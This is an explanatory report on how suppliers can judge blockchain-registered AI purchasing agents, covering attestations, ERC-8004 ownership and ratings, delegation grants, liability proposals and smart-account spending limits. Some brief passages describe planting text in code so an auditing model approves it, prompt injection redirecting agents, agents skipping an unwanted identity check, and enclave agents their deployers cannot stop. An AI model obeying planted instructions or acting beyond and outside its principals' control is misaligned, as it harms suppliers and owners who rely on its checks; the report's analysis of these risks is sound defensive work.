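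The test also ran on an ordinary processor that simulated an enclave, and it sent code to Google's Gemini model, so Google could have read the code. None of the 21 codebases was written to deceive an auditor, but a dishonest developer could plant text in the code that tells the model to approve it. Rowstron accepts that this could work, and relies on the signed record of every file the auditor read to expose the trick afterwards. That record would help in court, but the supplier would already have accepted the order. Allen and colleagues list audits of deliberately deceptive code as an open research question.

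Imamura points out that a developer may also run many audits and disclose only the favourable ones, so a supplier should specify which audit it requires and with which settings. An audit covers only what went into the enclave. A software library loaded at startup can change without changing the program's hash, and so can the purchasing agent's instructions if the operator keeps them in a separate file.

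### From a known developer to a well-behaved agent

People who value developer attestations usually reason, roughly, that a known developer has a reputation and can face legal action, so it will behave well, and therefore its agent will too.

Only some verified developers have much to lose if their attestation is false. A large software company has customers and assets at stake, while a company registered last week may have neither, and both can pass an identity check. Legal exposure is also uncertain. Otsuka and colleagues found that no country has a liability framework for autonomous AI agents, and that the EU's AI Act doesn't settle who is responsible when an agent exceeds its mandate. A company that signed a false statement may still be liable under ordinary contract law, which is one reason to want the claim in writing.

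A careless identity checker may also accept forged company documents, and someone who steals the developer's signing key can issue statements that pass every check. In the 2025 attack on Nx users, the malware was a version of a genuine tool, so knowing who made the tool would not have protected anyone who installed that version.

It is reasonable to expect an exposed developer to behave better than an anonymous one. Deterrence gives it a reason to test its product before release and not to steal from suppliers, but the developer can still make honest mistakes.

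The step from trusting the developer to trusting the agent is the weakest. A lawsuit can deter a company but not the model choosing the orders, which can't be penalized in court. The two agents in Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues' test skipped an identity check, though nobody wanted them to. The developer of the purchasing agent also doesn't run it. The operator can rewrite the instructions after release, and the developer's reputation is then attached to an agent that the developer has never tested.

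The argument is stronger as a case for recourse. If an order goes wrong, a supplier with a signed statement from a real company knows at least one party to contact, and may have a claim if the statement was false. That can be a good reason to deal with the agent, even though the statement gives little evidence of how the next order will go.

### Between the check and the order

Suppose the operator replaces the purchasing agent's model on 10 October, nine days after the builder signed its statement. A supplier who checks the statement on 20 October will find that its signature is valid, it hasn't expired, and it isn't on the revocation list. The statement is still true, because the builder did release version 2.3, but the supplier can no longer rely on it to know what is running.

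Expiry limits how long this can last, here to 82 days. A one-day statement would cut the limit to one day, but only if the builder checked the running agent again before each renewal. The short expiry achieves nothing if a script renews the statement automatically.

Revocation can close the gap sooner. The delay is the time the builder takes to notice the change and update the revocation list, plus the time until the supplier next reads it. If the builder notices after five days and updates the list a day later, and the supplier reads it daily, the gap is at most seven days instead of 82. But the operator may have no reason to tell the builder about the change, and the builder has no obvious duty to withdraw a true statement. The builder would have to promise in advance to find out about certain changes and withdraw the statement when they happen.

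Revocation works better for problems the issuer discovers, such as a flaw in version 2.3, than for a stolen signing key. The issuer can remove the stolen key from its DID document, but then every honest statement signed with that key also fails verification. The statements' dates can't be used to identify forgeries, because the thief can backdate them. A public log of issued statements would show which ones existed before the theft.

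Audit reports from enclaves have a similar weakness. Imamura's reports are meant to be reused and don't show that their findings are still current. If the processor's maker withdraws approval of the security software the enclave relied on, the report no longer passes the check and the developer has to rerun the audit, but a change in the agent's instructions has neither effect.

Checking for revocation also makes verifiable credentials less convenient, because a supplier could otherwise verify them without contacting the issuer. If the revocation address doesn't respond, the supplier has to either turn away an order that may be honest or accept a statement that the builder may have withdrawn. An attacker who can block the address will prefer suppliers who accept. Accepting may be sensible for a ten-cent data lookup, but for a 500 USDC order the supplier can reasonably wait until the address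 responds.

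## What does an ownership record settle?

An agent's registry entry shows which blockchain account owns it, and this settles who may edit or sell the entry. It doesn't settle who runs the agent, who built it, or who has to pay when an order goes wrong. The account may not belong to the company that most people would call the agent's owner.

### What the owner may do

Each entry in an ERC-8004 registry is a token that follows ERC-721, Ethereum's usual standard for non-fungible tokens. Whoever controls the account that holds the token can change the link to the registration file, add metadata, set or clear a payment wallet, and transfer the token. The owner can also authorise other addresses to manage the entry. ERC-721 lets those addresses transfer the token too, so a company that authorises a contractor to update its agent's entry also lets the contractor give the entry away.

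Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Identity Registry*, a guide to the contracts, explains why the payment wallet is separate from the owner's account. Owners typically keep the token under a well-protected key, which is inconvenient for daily use. The running agent holds the wallet's key, and if that key is stolen, the owner can replace it without moving the token. The guide also assumes the agent signs with this wallet and advises checking signatures against it. This check works for some agents, but not for the purchasing agent, which signs its orders with a different key.

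When the token changes hands, the contract empties the payment-wallet field. Otherwise the seller's agent could keep signing for an entry that now belongs to someone else, and the seller could keep receiving the agent's income. To fill the field again, the buyer has to name a new wallet and provide consent signed with that wallet's key. ChaosChain's *ERC-8004 Trustless Agents Reference Implementation*, a version of the contracts for a test network, recommends adding a nonce to this consent so that nobody can reuse it. Emptying the field affects only people and programs that read it, so the old wallet keeps its money and its key still works.

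An agent keeps its number and ratings when it is sold, because the contracts record ratings under the number, not the owner. Quicknode gives this as a main reason for choosing ERC-721, since a company that takes over an agent can also take over its history. Some suppliers may prefer an agent that has never changed owners. For them, the agent-identity service RNWY proposes a second token that nobody can transfer. But this token proves only that the same account still holds it. The owner could sell the account's private key, or the whole company, without moving either token.

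### When control follows another token

Some agents belong to another digital object, such as a character in a collection of tokens. A buyer of the character would expect to get its agent as well, but under ERC-8004 alone the seller could keep the agent's entry. ERC-8217, a proposed standard that Ethereum publishes, ties the two together:

1. The agent's entry receives a permanent metadata item with the address of a binding contract. Each blockchain has one official binding contract.
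2. The binding contract records what controls the entry. This can be another token (the master token), an account, or the owner or administrator of another smart contract.
3. Whoever holds the master token controls the entry, under rules that the binding contract sets.
4. When the holder sells the master token, control of the entry passes to the buyer.

The ERC-8004 ownership record doesn't change in such a sale, so a supplier that reads only that record would miss the sale. The registry also wouldn't clear the seller's payment wallet from the entry, because the entry's own token hasn't moved. ERC-8217 doesn't require the binding contract to clear it, so a careless buyer could leave the seller's wallet in place.

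Because the binding is permanent, a supplier needs to look it up only once. But an owner can't correct a mistaken binding or detach the agent from a stolen master token. ERC-8217 also leaves the exact rules of control to the binding contract, so anyone relying on the binding has to trust that contract's code. Control can even depend on something outside the registries. In the case of the chatbot Grok and the trading service Bankr, whoever controlled a social-media account also controlled a wallet.

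### Selling the purchasing agent

Suppose the purchasing agent's owner sells it to another company on 1 November, and both sides assume that transferring the token completes the sale.

| Part | What happens when the token moves | What the buyer still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the entry | Passes to the buyer | Nothing |
| Agent number and ratings | Stay with the entry | Nothing, though the ratings are about past work |
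| Payment-wallet field | Becomes empty | Name a new wallet |
| Registration file | Stays where it was | Move it, if it is on the seller's website |
| The 10,000 USDC | Stays in the seller's wallet | Arrange a separate transfer |
| Servers and model access | Stay with the operator | Take over the contracts or sign new ones |
| Instructions and memory | Stay on the operator's machine | Obtain copies |
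| Signing and administrative keys | Stay with whoever has them | Replace them |

Two programs can now pass for the purchasing agent. The operator's original may still be running with its old instructions and signing key, while the buyer can attach a completely different program to the registry entry. A supplier that checks signatures against the DID document would accept the original, but one that starts from the registry would find the buyer's program, along with ratings that the original earned. The builder's statement about version 2.3 names the DID, not the token, so it still applies to the original until 31 December.

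The buyer can avoid much of this by having the seller replace the keys in the DID document before paying. If the money is in an ordinary account, the buyer should also have it moved to a new one, in case anyone kept a copy of the old account's key.

A buyer may also want the entry only for its good ratings. Quicknode notes that a hostile buyer can't erase the agent's history but can point the link at a new file with any name and services. A supplier can protect itself by storing the hash of a registration file it trusts and checking later versions against it. It can also treat a sudden change of link after a transfer as a warning sign. Neither check would detect a buyer who kept the file but replaced the model.

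If another firm buys the owner outright, the token doesn't move and the registry doesn't change, even though different people now decide what the agent is for.

### The account on the entry

An agent's recorded owner, operator, developer and legally responsible party can all be different, and the registry identifies only the recorded owner, by an account address. That account may belong to a platform. Brickken's *x402 agent transfer ownership*, a page of technical documentation, describes an arrangement in which Brickken keeps custody of an agent's token and carries out the owner's functions. A supplier who looks up the owner finds Brickken, not the customer, until the token moves to another account. After that, Brickken can no longer carry out those functions or reverse the transfer.

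Xiong and colleagues used the Gini coefficient to measure how evenly agent entries are spread across owner accounts. The coefficient is 0 if every account has the same number of entries and close to 1 if one account has nearly all of them.

| | Ethereum | Base | BNB Smart Chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient | 0.733 | 0.708 | 0.133 |
| Entries held by the top 1% of accounts | 58.5% | 54.9% | 12.1% |
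| Entries held by the top 10% of accounts | Over 70% | Over 70% | 22.1% |

A platform can register an agent without operating it, so the high figures for Ethereum and Base don't mean that a few companies run most of the agents there. The researchers looked at the 50 accounts on each blockchain that had received the most new entries, and linked 9,726 of those entries to seven platforms. Execution Market had passed 125 of its 194 tokens on to 40 other addresses. Olas kept 605 tokens in a shared contract, each linked to a different service, and UniAgent kept 1,243 to connect agents' identities to assets.

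The low Gini coefficient for BNB Smart Chain is just as easy to misread, because it measures concentration among accounts. One person could register each agent from a separate account, making ownership look widespread. About 85% of the usable agent descriptions on that blockchain follow one of two templates, so many of the entries may have a common origin. Nobody knows how many people or companies control the accounts.

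*Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports that agents and the people around them nevertheless tend to treat the owner as the one who answers for an agent. But it also finds that the agents didn't reliably behave as if they were accountable to their owners. It leaves open whether responsibility should fall on the owner, the user who set off the behaviour, or the organisation that deployed the agent.

### Who authorised the agent?

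Someone can own the purchasing agent's entry without having told the agent to buy anything. To show that the agent has authority to act, the principal can sign a delegation credential, which states that a particular agent may act on the principal's behalf within certain limits and until a certain date.

Saavedra Martinez (2026), in *Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration*, proposes a credential of this kind called a delegation grant. The purchasing agent's owner might sign a grant that lets did:agent:1234 order from the three suppliers, for up to 500 USDC a day, until 31 December. If the purchasing agent gives part of the job to a second agent, it signs another grant, which can only narrow the authority, perhaps to one supplier and 100 USDC a day. A supplier that receives an order from the second agent then computes Verify(C, π,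 Δ, P, S), which is true only if all of these are in order:

- **C**, the credentials, such as one that identifies the owner as a registered company;
- **π**, the proof that the second agent controls its key;
- **Δ**, the chain of grants leading back to a principal the supplier trusts, with no grant wider than the one before it;
- **P**, the supplier's own policy on which issuers and limits to accept;
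- **S**, recent information on whether anyone has revoked a grant or credential.

In this design, the principal is accountable for signing the grant and the agent for using it. Software can't pay damages, so its operator would probably have to pay the agent's share. Saavedra Martinez treats a blockchain as an optional way to protect the records.

The grant is more useful than the ownership record when the agent is sold, because the buyer gets the token but not the seller's authority. The seller should revoke its grant, and the buyer should sign a new one. If the seller forgets and the operator's original agent keeps ordering, a supplier can see that those orders still carry the seller's authorisation and has a reason to bill the seller.

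A grant doesn't stop an agent from exceeding it. If the purchasing agent orders 500 USDC of goods from each of the three suppliers on the same day, no supplier can tell from its own orders that the total is 1,500 USDC. A limit in the wallet could stop the second and third payments.

ERC-8226, a draft standard mentioned in the *ERC-8004* forum thread, would build a similar check into tokens for regulated assets. When an agent tries to transfer such a token, the token's contract would look up the principal behind the agent rather than rely on the signing key. This works only for tokens whose developers have built in the check.

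*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes to register every AI system to an identified legal person and to check the system's authority before each action the scheme covers. It would also record how long the software takes to stop after its authority legally ends. For the purchasing agent, this record would show which orders the original placed after the sale.

### A company for each agent

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp, that would answer for an agent's acts. Humans would own it and AI systems would run it. Like an ordinary company, it could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. An AI manager would hold the A-corp's main private key and could issue narrower permissions to other AI systems, such as permission to spend up to $100. The law would treat anything signed with valid credentials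 as the A-corp's own act, even if one of its AI systems had exceeded its instructions.

An A-corp would stay responsible through most of the changes that make the purchasing agent hard to identify. If the operator replaces the model, or a supplier's web page misleads it, the same A-corp is still responsible for the next order. If the owner sells the A-corp, the sale takes effect only once it is publicly recorded, as with land. The rule is harshest when someone copies a key, because Arbel and colleagues treat a verified signature as conclusive, which seems to make the A-corp liable for the thief's orders too.

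Having someone to sue does not guarantee payment, because Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, at least at first. Suppose the purchasing agent's A-corp has 2,000 USDC left when it causes a supplier a loss of 8,000 USDC. The supplier would normally recover only 2,000. To get the rest from the owner, it would have to show, for example, that the owner had given the A-corp too little money for its risks, mixed its money with their own, or personally ordered the wrongdoing. Arbel and colleagues defend limited liability partly as an incentive to use A-corps, and would accept stricter rules if experience showed a need for them. A supplier would therefore want to know how much money an A-corp holds as well as who owns it.

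Arbel and colleagues also claim, more ambitiously, that A-corps would give AI systems themselves a reason to obey the law. An AI system needs money and computing power for almost any goal. If the A-corp holds these, a court can take them away, so an AI manager has a reason to avoid incurring damages and to share its keys only with systems whose goals it trusts. A-corps with poor managers would run out of money and disappear. The argument requires only that AI systems behave as if they pursue goals, whether or not they are conscious.

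The claim about AI incentives assumes that agents plan far enough ahead for a loss of funds to matter to them. The purchasing agent may have no goal beyond today's order, and its operator can replace its model tomorrow. A prompt injection can also redirect it, however much its A-corp stands to lose. With an agent like this, it is the human owner who has a reason to be careful. A-corps would still help identify that owner even if the claim about incentives were wrong.

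### A national register or a blockchain?

A-corps would need a register, preferably a national one, that lists each A-corp with its owners and public keys. It could also list what each key may do, such as make commitments of up to $10,000 in one market. A supplier would check an order against the register in a fraction of a second. Arbel and colleagues expect many businesses to want this, but they don't expect voluntary demand to be enough, because a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never chose to deal with it, and both sides of an illegal trade prefer anonymity. Arbel and colleagues therefore want the law eventually to require agents to register before taking significant public actions, and to require businesses to check.

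The article is less clear about what a supplier would learn. It calls for ownership changes to be recorded publicly, but also says the credentials needn't reveal the owner in ordinary dealings, just as a shop doesn't need to know who is behind a valid card number.

ERC-8004 already provides a public, on-chain list of agents and owners, but Arbel and colleagues would rather not use a blockchain. They argue that blockchains are often slow and hard to govern. They also argue that the designers of blockchains wanted anonymity and no role for government, while A-corps are meant to connect AI systems to known humans whom a government can hold to account. Browsers already use certificates to verify websites billions of times a day without a blockchain.

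The complaint about speed is the weakest, since looking up a blockchain entry requires no transaction and only changes have to wait. Anonymity is also avoidable, because a registry contract could accept only accounts whose holders an authority had identified. The argument about governance is stronger. If a thief uses a stolen key to transfer an agent's token, a court can order a state registrar to correct the record, but the transfer is valid under the ERC-8004 contract.

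Supporters of open registries want agents to have portable identifiers that nobody can censor, which a national register can't easily offer. The 2025 *ERC-8004* draft aims to give every agent one, and Xiong and colleagues add that smart contracts can read open registry records directly. A developer whose country has no register, or whose government refuses to list the agent, could still use an open registry. Arbel and colleagues accept that international coordination would be slow, and suggest that countries recognise each other's A-corps as they do ordinary companies.

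The two sides are closer on liability than this dispute suggests. *The Agent Economy* (2026), which favours blockchains, proposes holding an agent's human creator or operator fully liable at first, and later shifting towards insurance and collateral that the agent deposits in advance. It cautions that full liability would lead creators and operators to keep agents under tight control, though a supplier might welcome that. Collateral could compensate a supplier even if the owner stayed anonymous, but someone would still have to decide whether the claim was valid, and the loss could exceed the deposit.

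ETHOS, a 2025 proposal described in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), combines the two. It would pair a global blockchain-based registry with special legal entities for AI and compulsory insurance.

### Who answers for an agent under current law?

The law doesn't treat AI agents as persons who can owe damages, so a supplier has to find a human or company that is liable under rules written for other situations. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) cites the legal scholar Baeyaert, who would keep it that way and rely on strict liability (which requires no fault), vicarious liability (for what others do on one's behalf) and product liability. *Toward Web 4.0* describes it as unresolved how these rules would apply to agents on a blockchain, for instance when a user's agent hires another agent, and whether a smart contract's code could count as a legal limit on an agent's authority.

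Singapore's January 2026 framework for AI agents is voluntary, but *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* reports that organisations remain legally accountable for their agents' actions whether or not they follow the framework. Because three companies are behind the purchasing agent, a supplier would still have to establish whose agent it is.

Recent US law has done little to settle this. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires certain developers of the most advanced models to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades human control. It doesn't establish whom a supplier can sue over a bad order. Federal policy has moved away from the ownership disclosure that A-corps would need. Arbel and colleagues note that by March 2025 the US Treasury had exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting their owners to a federal database.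 Delaware and Wyoming let people form limited liability companies without naming the owners in the founding documents. Delaware also requires a corporation's directors to be human.

Statutes in Wyoming and Tennessee recognise decentralised autonomous organisations, which people can govern through software on a blockchain. Arbel and colleagues see these statutes as a step towards A-corps, but *Toward Web 4.0* lists as an open question whether such organisations can have AI members.

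*Delegation Rights* (2026) suggests dividing responsibility according to who could best have prevented the harm. The agent's provider would be responsible for actions outside the agent's authority and for ignoring a revocation. The platform where the agent acts would be responsible for careless security and for rejecting valid credentials without good reason. The account holder would be responsible for fraudulent instructions and for knowingly authorising a malicious agent. If the purchasing agent's operator ignored the seller's revocation and kept ordering, the operator would pay. It is less clear who would be liable for an honest mistake within the agent's authority, such as paying the same invoice twice.

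Any such division is harder to apply when nobody can control the agent. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) notes that people usually hold a machine's operator responsible, or its manufacturer if the machine departs from its specification, but an autonomous agent may have no human operator. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes agents that generate their keys inside an enclave, where even the person who deployed them can't extract the keys or inspect or stop the agents. Spore.fun, launched in 2024, already runs agents that hold their own wallets, issue tokens to pay for their operation and create successors. The registry could still list an owner for such an agent, but the owner might be unable to stop it. Compulsory insurance or collateral makes most sense here, because there may be nobody else who can pay a victim.

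## Do ratings on a blockchain predict how an agent will behave?

A supplier that can't be sure who would pay for a bad order can still look at how the agent has behaved before. ERC-8004's Reputation Registry, a smart contract that records ratings of agents, is meant to provide that record. At present its ratings are poor evidence, because almost none come with proof that the rater dealt with the agent, and most of the raters appear to be coordinated. Honest ratings would be more useful, but only while the agent that earned them is still the one placing the orders.

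### How the registry works

Any blockchain account may rate an agent, except the agent's owner and the addresses the owner has authorised. The designers mainly had in mind customers rating agents they have hired, but a supplier could also rate a purchasing agent on whether its orders were correct. A rating is a number with up to two tags for what it measures. The rater can add a link to a file with details, such as the task or a proof of payment. The contract stores the number and tags, while the link goes into the blockchain's log, which people can read but other smart contracts can't. If a rater withdraws a rating, the contract marks it as withdrawn but keeps it visible.

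The superseded 2025 draft from Ethereum required an agent to sign a permission before a customer could rate it. One team in the *ERC-8004* forum thread objected that this discouraged feedback without stopping fake customers, and the live version has no such step. An agent can no longer withhold permission from an unhappy customer, but it also can't stop strangers from rating it.

The number in a rating can measure almost anything. Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Reputation Registry* (2026) describes this flexibility as deliberate. SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide* gives examples that include an uptime of 99.77% and a response time of 560 milliseconds. Averaging the two gives a meaningless figure of about 330. Filtering by tag doesn't always help, because raters on Ethereum used the tag "review" for both five-point and hundred-point scales.

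The contract has no official score for an agent. Anyone who wants one chooses which raters to include and, optionally, a tag, and the contract returns the plain average of the matching ratings. Two suppliers can therefore get different scores for the same agent. Quicknode uses its own rules for the scores on its website, counting only approved tags and ignoring numbers outside 0 to 100. An agent with no qualifying ratings scores 0, the same as an agent whose ratings are all 0.

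According to Ethereum's draft, fake identities can inflate ratings, and the protocol only makes the signals public in a common format. The designers expect others to build the scoring, for example by rating the raters, and never offered the plain average as a finished score. That division of labour is reasonable, but anyone who builds a score still has to start from the ratings in the registry.

### Who writes the ratings?

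Xiong and colleagues collected every rating on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base up to 13 May 2026. They fetched the linked files, looked for payments by the raters, and traced where the raters' accounts got their first coins.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Raters | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings with no evidence of an interaction | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
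| Raters flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged raters | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing those | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

"No evidence" means that the rating had no readable file, or that its file contained neither a payment reference nor a link to a task. Such a rating can still be genuine, since a service that checks whether agents are online doesn't need to buy anything from them. On Base, only 6.2% of raters had ever sent USDC in the way x402 does, but some of the others may have paid from another account or through a custodian.

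The flagging relies on new accounts usually needing coins to pay transaction fees. The researchers found the first account to send coins to each rater, then traced that account's first funder, and so on. They treated raters whose trails led back to the same account as a possible coordinated campaign, even across blockchains.

This method can flag innocent people. Customers who withdraw coins from the same exchange, or users of a platform that pays their first fees, may share a first funder without knowing each other. The researchers don't describe excluding exchanges' wallets as funders. They did exclude smart contracts, so the method can also miss campaigns. On Base, one operator funded 80 accounts through a smart contract. Each account gave ten agents a rating of 100, and 79 made no transactions after that.

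The raters' behaviour supports the largest findings. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 accounts with a common funder wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, about three quarters of all ratings there, and 73% of those ratings were exactly 70. Independent customers don't rate like this, but it is less clear that all of it is fraud. The evidence for coordination is stronger than the evidence that praise was bought. For agents that also had other ratings, the flagged ratings typically raised the score by 11 points on Ethereum, lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain and barely changed it on Base. Some flagged raters may be automated testing services.

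The number of ratings is also a poor measure of trust. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* reports that more active agents receive more feedback, probably because they have more chances to receive it. Agents rarely rate each other.

Xiong and colleagues did not test whether highly rated agents later do better work. Their closest evidence comes from 159 agents that claim to be registered on both BNB Smart Chain and Base and have ratings on each. If ratings measured something stable about an agent, its scores on the two blockchains should be similar, but there was almost no correlation between them (0.05, where 1 would be perfect agreement). This is weak evidence about agents because the double registrations are unverified and the scores mix different tags, but it is a good reason not to carry a score from one blockchain to another.

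### The price of a better score

Suppose an agent has 20 honest ratings that average 80, and its owner wants an average of 90. The owner can't rate the agent from the account that owns it, but can open new accounts. The existing ratings add up to 1,600. After k new ratings of 100, the average is

(1,600 + 100k) / (20 + k)

The average reaches 90 after 20 added ratings of 100. The median fee for a rating on Base was $0.0027, so the 20 ratings would cost about 5 cents. On Ethereum, at $0.055 each, they would cost $1.10. Raising the average of n ratings from m to t takes n(t − m)/(100 − t) added ratings of 100, rounded up.

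Most agents have fewer than 20 ratings, so it takes fewer new ratings to raise their scores. For ratings on a hundred-point scale, Xiong and colleagues calculated that the median agent on each blockchain needed only one more rating of 100 to reach a score of 90.

All this assumes that whoever calculates the score ignores ratings above 100. The contract itself accepts numbers up to 10^38. If the score is a plain average, the owner can raise it to 90 with one rating of 290, since (1,600 + 290)/21 is 90. A rival could cut the same agent's score to zero with one rating of −1,600. Even the most-rated agent in the study, with 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, would drop to zero after a single rating of about −155,000.

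### When the agent changes and the score doesn't

Now suppose every rating is honest. The purchasing agent has 200 ratings averaging 95 when its operator replaces the model, and its work with the new model earns an average of 60. After 20 of these poor ratings, the agent's average is still about 92, and it falls below 90 only after 34. With 2,000 earlier ratings, it would take 334, so the longer an agent's good record, the longer its average can hide a change.

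The contract doesn't require a rating to include the version of the agent being rated. *erc 8004 contracts*, documentation for a copy of the contracts, recommends putting the model and version in the optional file. A rater could also put the version in a tag, which would let suppliers average only the ratings for that version. But the rater usually knows only which version the agent claimed to be running.

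A developer in the *ERC-8004* thread questioned more broadly whether past scores are useful, since the same agent can produce different results for the same task, and a trading agent that once earned 200% may lose money in a different market. Random variation doesn't make past scores useless. If an agent has filled 95 of 100 orders correctly and nothing about it has changed, a supplier can reasonably expect it to get most of the next 100 right. The trading example is a stronger objection, because the market produced part of the return and the rating doesn't separate that part from the agent's own contribution.

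Past conduct is good evidence of future conduct when the same software is doing similar work under similar conditions. Fifty correctly filled orders for 5 USDC each are weaker evidence of how the agent will handle an order for 500, because a dishonest operator might fill small orders properly to win a large one. Ratings from ordinary customers also provide little evidence of how the agent will react to a web page designed to mislead it.

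A supplier can use ratings to learn about the people behind an agent as well as its software. An operator that has chosen and tested its models carefully will probably do so again, and it has a good record to protect. This evidence about the operator can still be useful after the model is replaced, but not after a new operator takes over.

| Event | What the old ratings still tell a supplier |
|---|---|
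| New model | How careful the operator has been, but little about the new model's mistakes |
| Edited instructions or tools | Something about the parts that stayed the same, if the supplier knows which those are |
| Copied key | Nothing about the thief |
| New owner | How the agent works if the software and operator stay, but not what the new owner will use it for |
| Misled agent or lost memory | How it handles ordinary orders with its memory intact |

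Other systems for recording trust have the same problem. Under a proposed Ethereum standard for trust between holders of ENS names, which are readable names for blockchain accounts, someone who acquires a name inherits the trust that others have placed in it. Short expiry dates limit part of the risk. A supplier could similarly count only ratings from the past 30 days. If the purchasing agent's model changed on 10 October, the score would include no ratings of the old model by 10 November. However, the supplier would also discard most of the evidence about agents that hadn't changed.

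An owner can escape an agent's bad ratings by registering the agent again. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposal for linking an agent's entries on several blockchains, would keep penalties on the agent's main identity even after the owner unlinks the entry that earned them. The owner could presumably still start over with a new main identity, so a supplier shouldn't take an empty record as evidence of good behavior.

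### Making fake ratings harder

Xiong and colleagues recommend that every rating refer to a real interaction, such as a completed x402 payment. The registry would have to verify the reference, which nobody does at present. On Base, 92.6% of the ratings that claimed a payment proof came from flagged raters, the same share as among ratings without any evidence. Of 669 ratings on Base with an x402 payment reference, 668 led to a single shared contract that holds money for many sellers, so the payment alone didn't show which agent had earned it. Even with verification, an owner could still pay their own agent from a second account and get the money back, minus fees.

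They also recommend replacing the average with a median, which would stop one absurd number from deciding the score. The owner in the example above could still raise the score, because if all 20 honest ratings are 80, then 20 fake ratings of 100 bring the median to 90 too.

Limiting each principal's influence would help more. If the registry knew that one person had submitted the 20 fake ratings and counted them as one, the average would rise only to 81. Xiong and colleagues suggest grouping raters by shared funding or by a verified identity, and extending the ban on self-rating to every account the owner has funded. Grouping by funding would repeat the errors described above, so an exchange's honest customers might be counted as one rater. Grouping by verified identity would be more accurate, but it would exclude anonymous raters, whom the registry now admits.

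Some developers would rather make agents put money at risk. AgentBond, a test-network system described in the *ERC-8004* thread, requires an agent to deposit USDC before it takes a job. The agent can lose the deposit to the customer if two of three reviewers decide against it. AgentBond then computes a reputation score from completed jobs and lost deposits. An owner could inflate this score by hiring their own agent through another account and approving the work, although AgentBond's developer argues that nobody can fake the record because every item is a blockchain transaction. The deposit is more useful than the score because it can compensate a customer even if the agent had a perfect record before the job.

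### Limiting the loss instead

Zhang, Luo and Kate (2026), in *AgentValve*, give up on a single score and treat reputation as an amount of money that one agent is willing to risk on another. A buyer can pay a seller only if a chain of such trust connects them:

1. Suppose the buyer trusts an intermediary for 10 USDC, and the intermediary trusts the seller for 5. The buyer can then pay the seller up to 5 USDC.
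2. When the buyer pays 5, a smart contract transfers the money and reserves 5 USDC of trust on both links, so no other payment can rely on it.
3. If the buyer reports good service, the contract releases the reserved trust and adds a direct link of 5 USDC from buyer to seller. If the buyer reports bad service, the reserved trust is gone for good. If the buyer reports nothing before a deadline, the contract releases it and adds no link.

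This makes fake identities useless on their own. Suppose honest agents trust a dishonest group for 20 USDC in total. The group can create 10,000 more sellers that vouch for one another, but every payment from an honest buyer still has to cross a link between an honest agent and the group, so honest buyers can have at most 20 USDC at risk at any moment. The first trust comes from a set of starting accounts, which the design assumes are honest. A new seller can get trust from one of them by paying a non-refundable fee equal to the amount of trust it receives.

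In the researchers' simulations, the amount at risk stayed the same with up to 10,000 fake identities, consistent with their proof. Honest buyers may also be unable to pay, which is a harder problem. On a network derived from about six months of Ethereum transactions, 44 of 100 sampled payments could not be made by any route, and the system could process only 50 with its most generous settings. Nearly all payments went through on a larger, denser artificial network, so the design may suit a mature market better than today's. Processing a payment over a single direct link would cost about $0.04 to $0.21 on Ethereum, which is too much for most x402 payments.

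The limit applies to losses at any one moment, not to total losses over time. A seller can serve customers well for months, build up trust with each good report, and then cheat them for the full amount of that trust. If buyers don't notice a fraud before the deadline, the contract restores the trust and the seller can cheat them again. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge both problems. A new model running under the seller's identity would also inherit all the trust the old one had earned.

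## How does a blockchain enforce limits on what an agent may spend or do?

An owner can limit what an agent spends without having to predict its behaviour. The owner puts the money in a smart account, a wallet that is itself a smart contract, and sets rules that the contract checks before any money moves. The purchasing agent's limit of 500 USDC a day then applies whichever model chooses the orders, because the contract checks the key and the payment, not the model. A signature, a developer attestation or a good rating can't provide that guarantee. The guarantee still depends on what the rules cover, where the checks run and who else can move the money.

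### One payment, from decision to settlement

Under *ERC-4337*, an Ethereum standard for smart accounts, the account's own code determines which signatures it accepts and what each one can authorize. The owner can therefore keep the main key and give the agent a session key, which the account accepts only for specified actions, amounts and times.

Suppose the owner's smart account holds the 10,000 USDC, the agent has a session key, and it wants to buy goods for 180 USDC from one of the three suppliers:

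1. The model chooses the goods and tells its wallet tool to pay. Its instructions may mention the 500 USDC limit, but nothing at this stage enforces it.
2. The tool writes the payment as a UserOperation, the standard's format for a request to a smart account. It contains the account's address, a nonce, the action and the highest acceptable fee.
3. If a wallet company holds the session key, its server can compare the request with the owner's limits and refuse to sign. If the operator's software holds the key, it signs at once.
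4. The tool sends the signed request to a bundler, a service that packs several requests into one transaction. The bundler first tries out the account's checks on its own computer and drops any request that fails.
5. The bundler submits the transaction to the EntryPoint, a shared smart contract. The EntryPoint checks the nonce and has the account check the signature. The account also returns the start and end times of the key's permission, and the request is valid only between them.
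6. The EntryPoint calls the account again to make the payment. The account's code compares the recipient, the amount and the day's total with the owner's rules.
7. The USDC contract checks that the account has 180 USDC and moves the money to the supplier.

The smart account's checks run on the blockchain, so the operator can't bypass them by changing the agent's software. The bundler can't alter the payment, because the signature covers the whole request. If the bundler ignores the request, the agent can use another one.

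A smart account can still fail to enforce the daily limit. The EntryPoint validates every request in a bundle before it carries out any of them. Suppose the account checks the day's total during validation but updates it only when it pays. If the agent sends two requests for 400 USDC and they end up in the same bundle, both pass because the total is still zero, and 800 USDC leaves the account. The account can prevent this by checking and updating the total in the same step.

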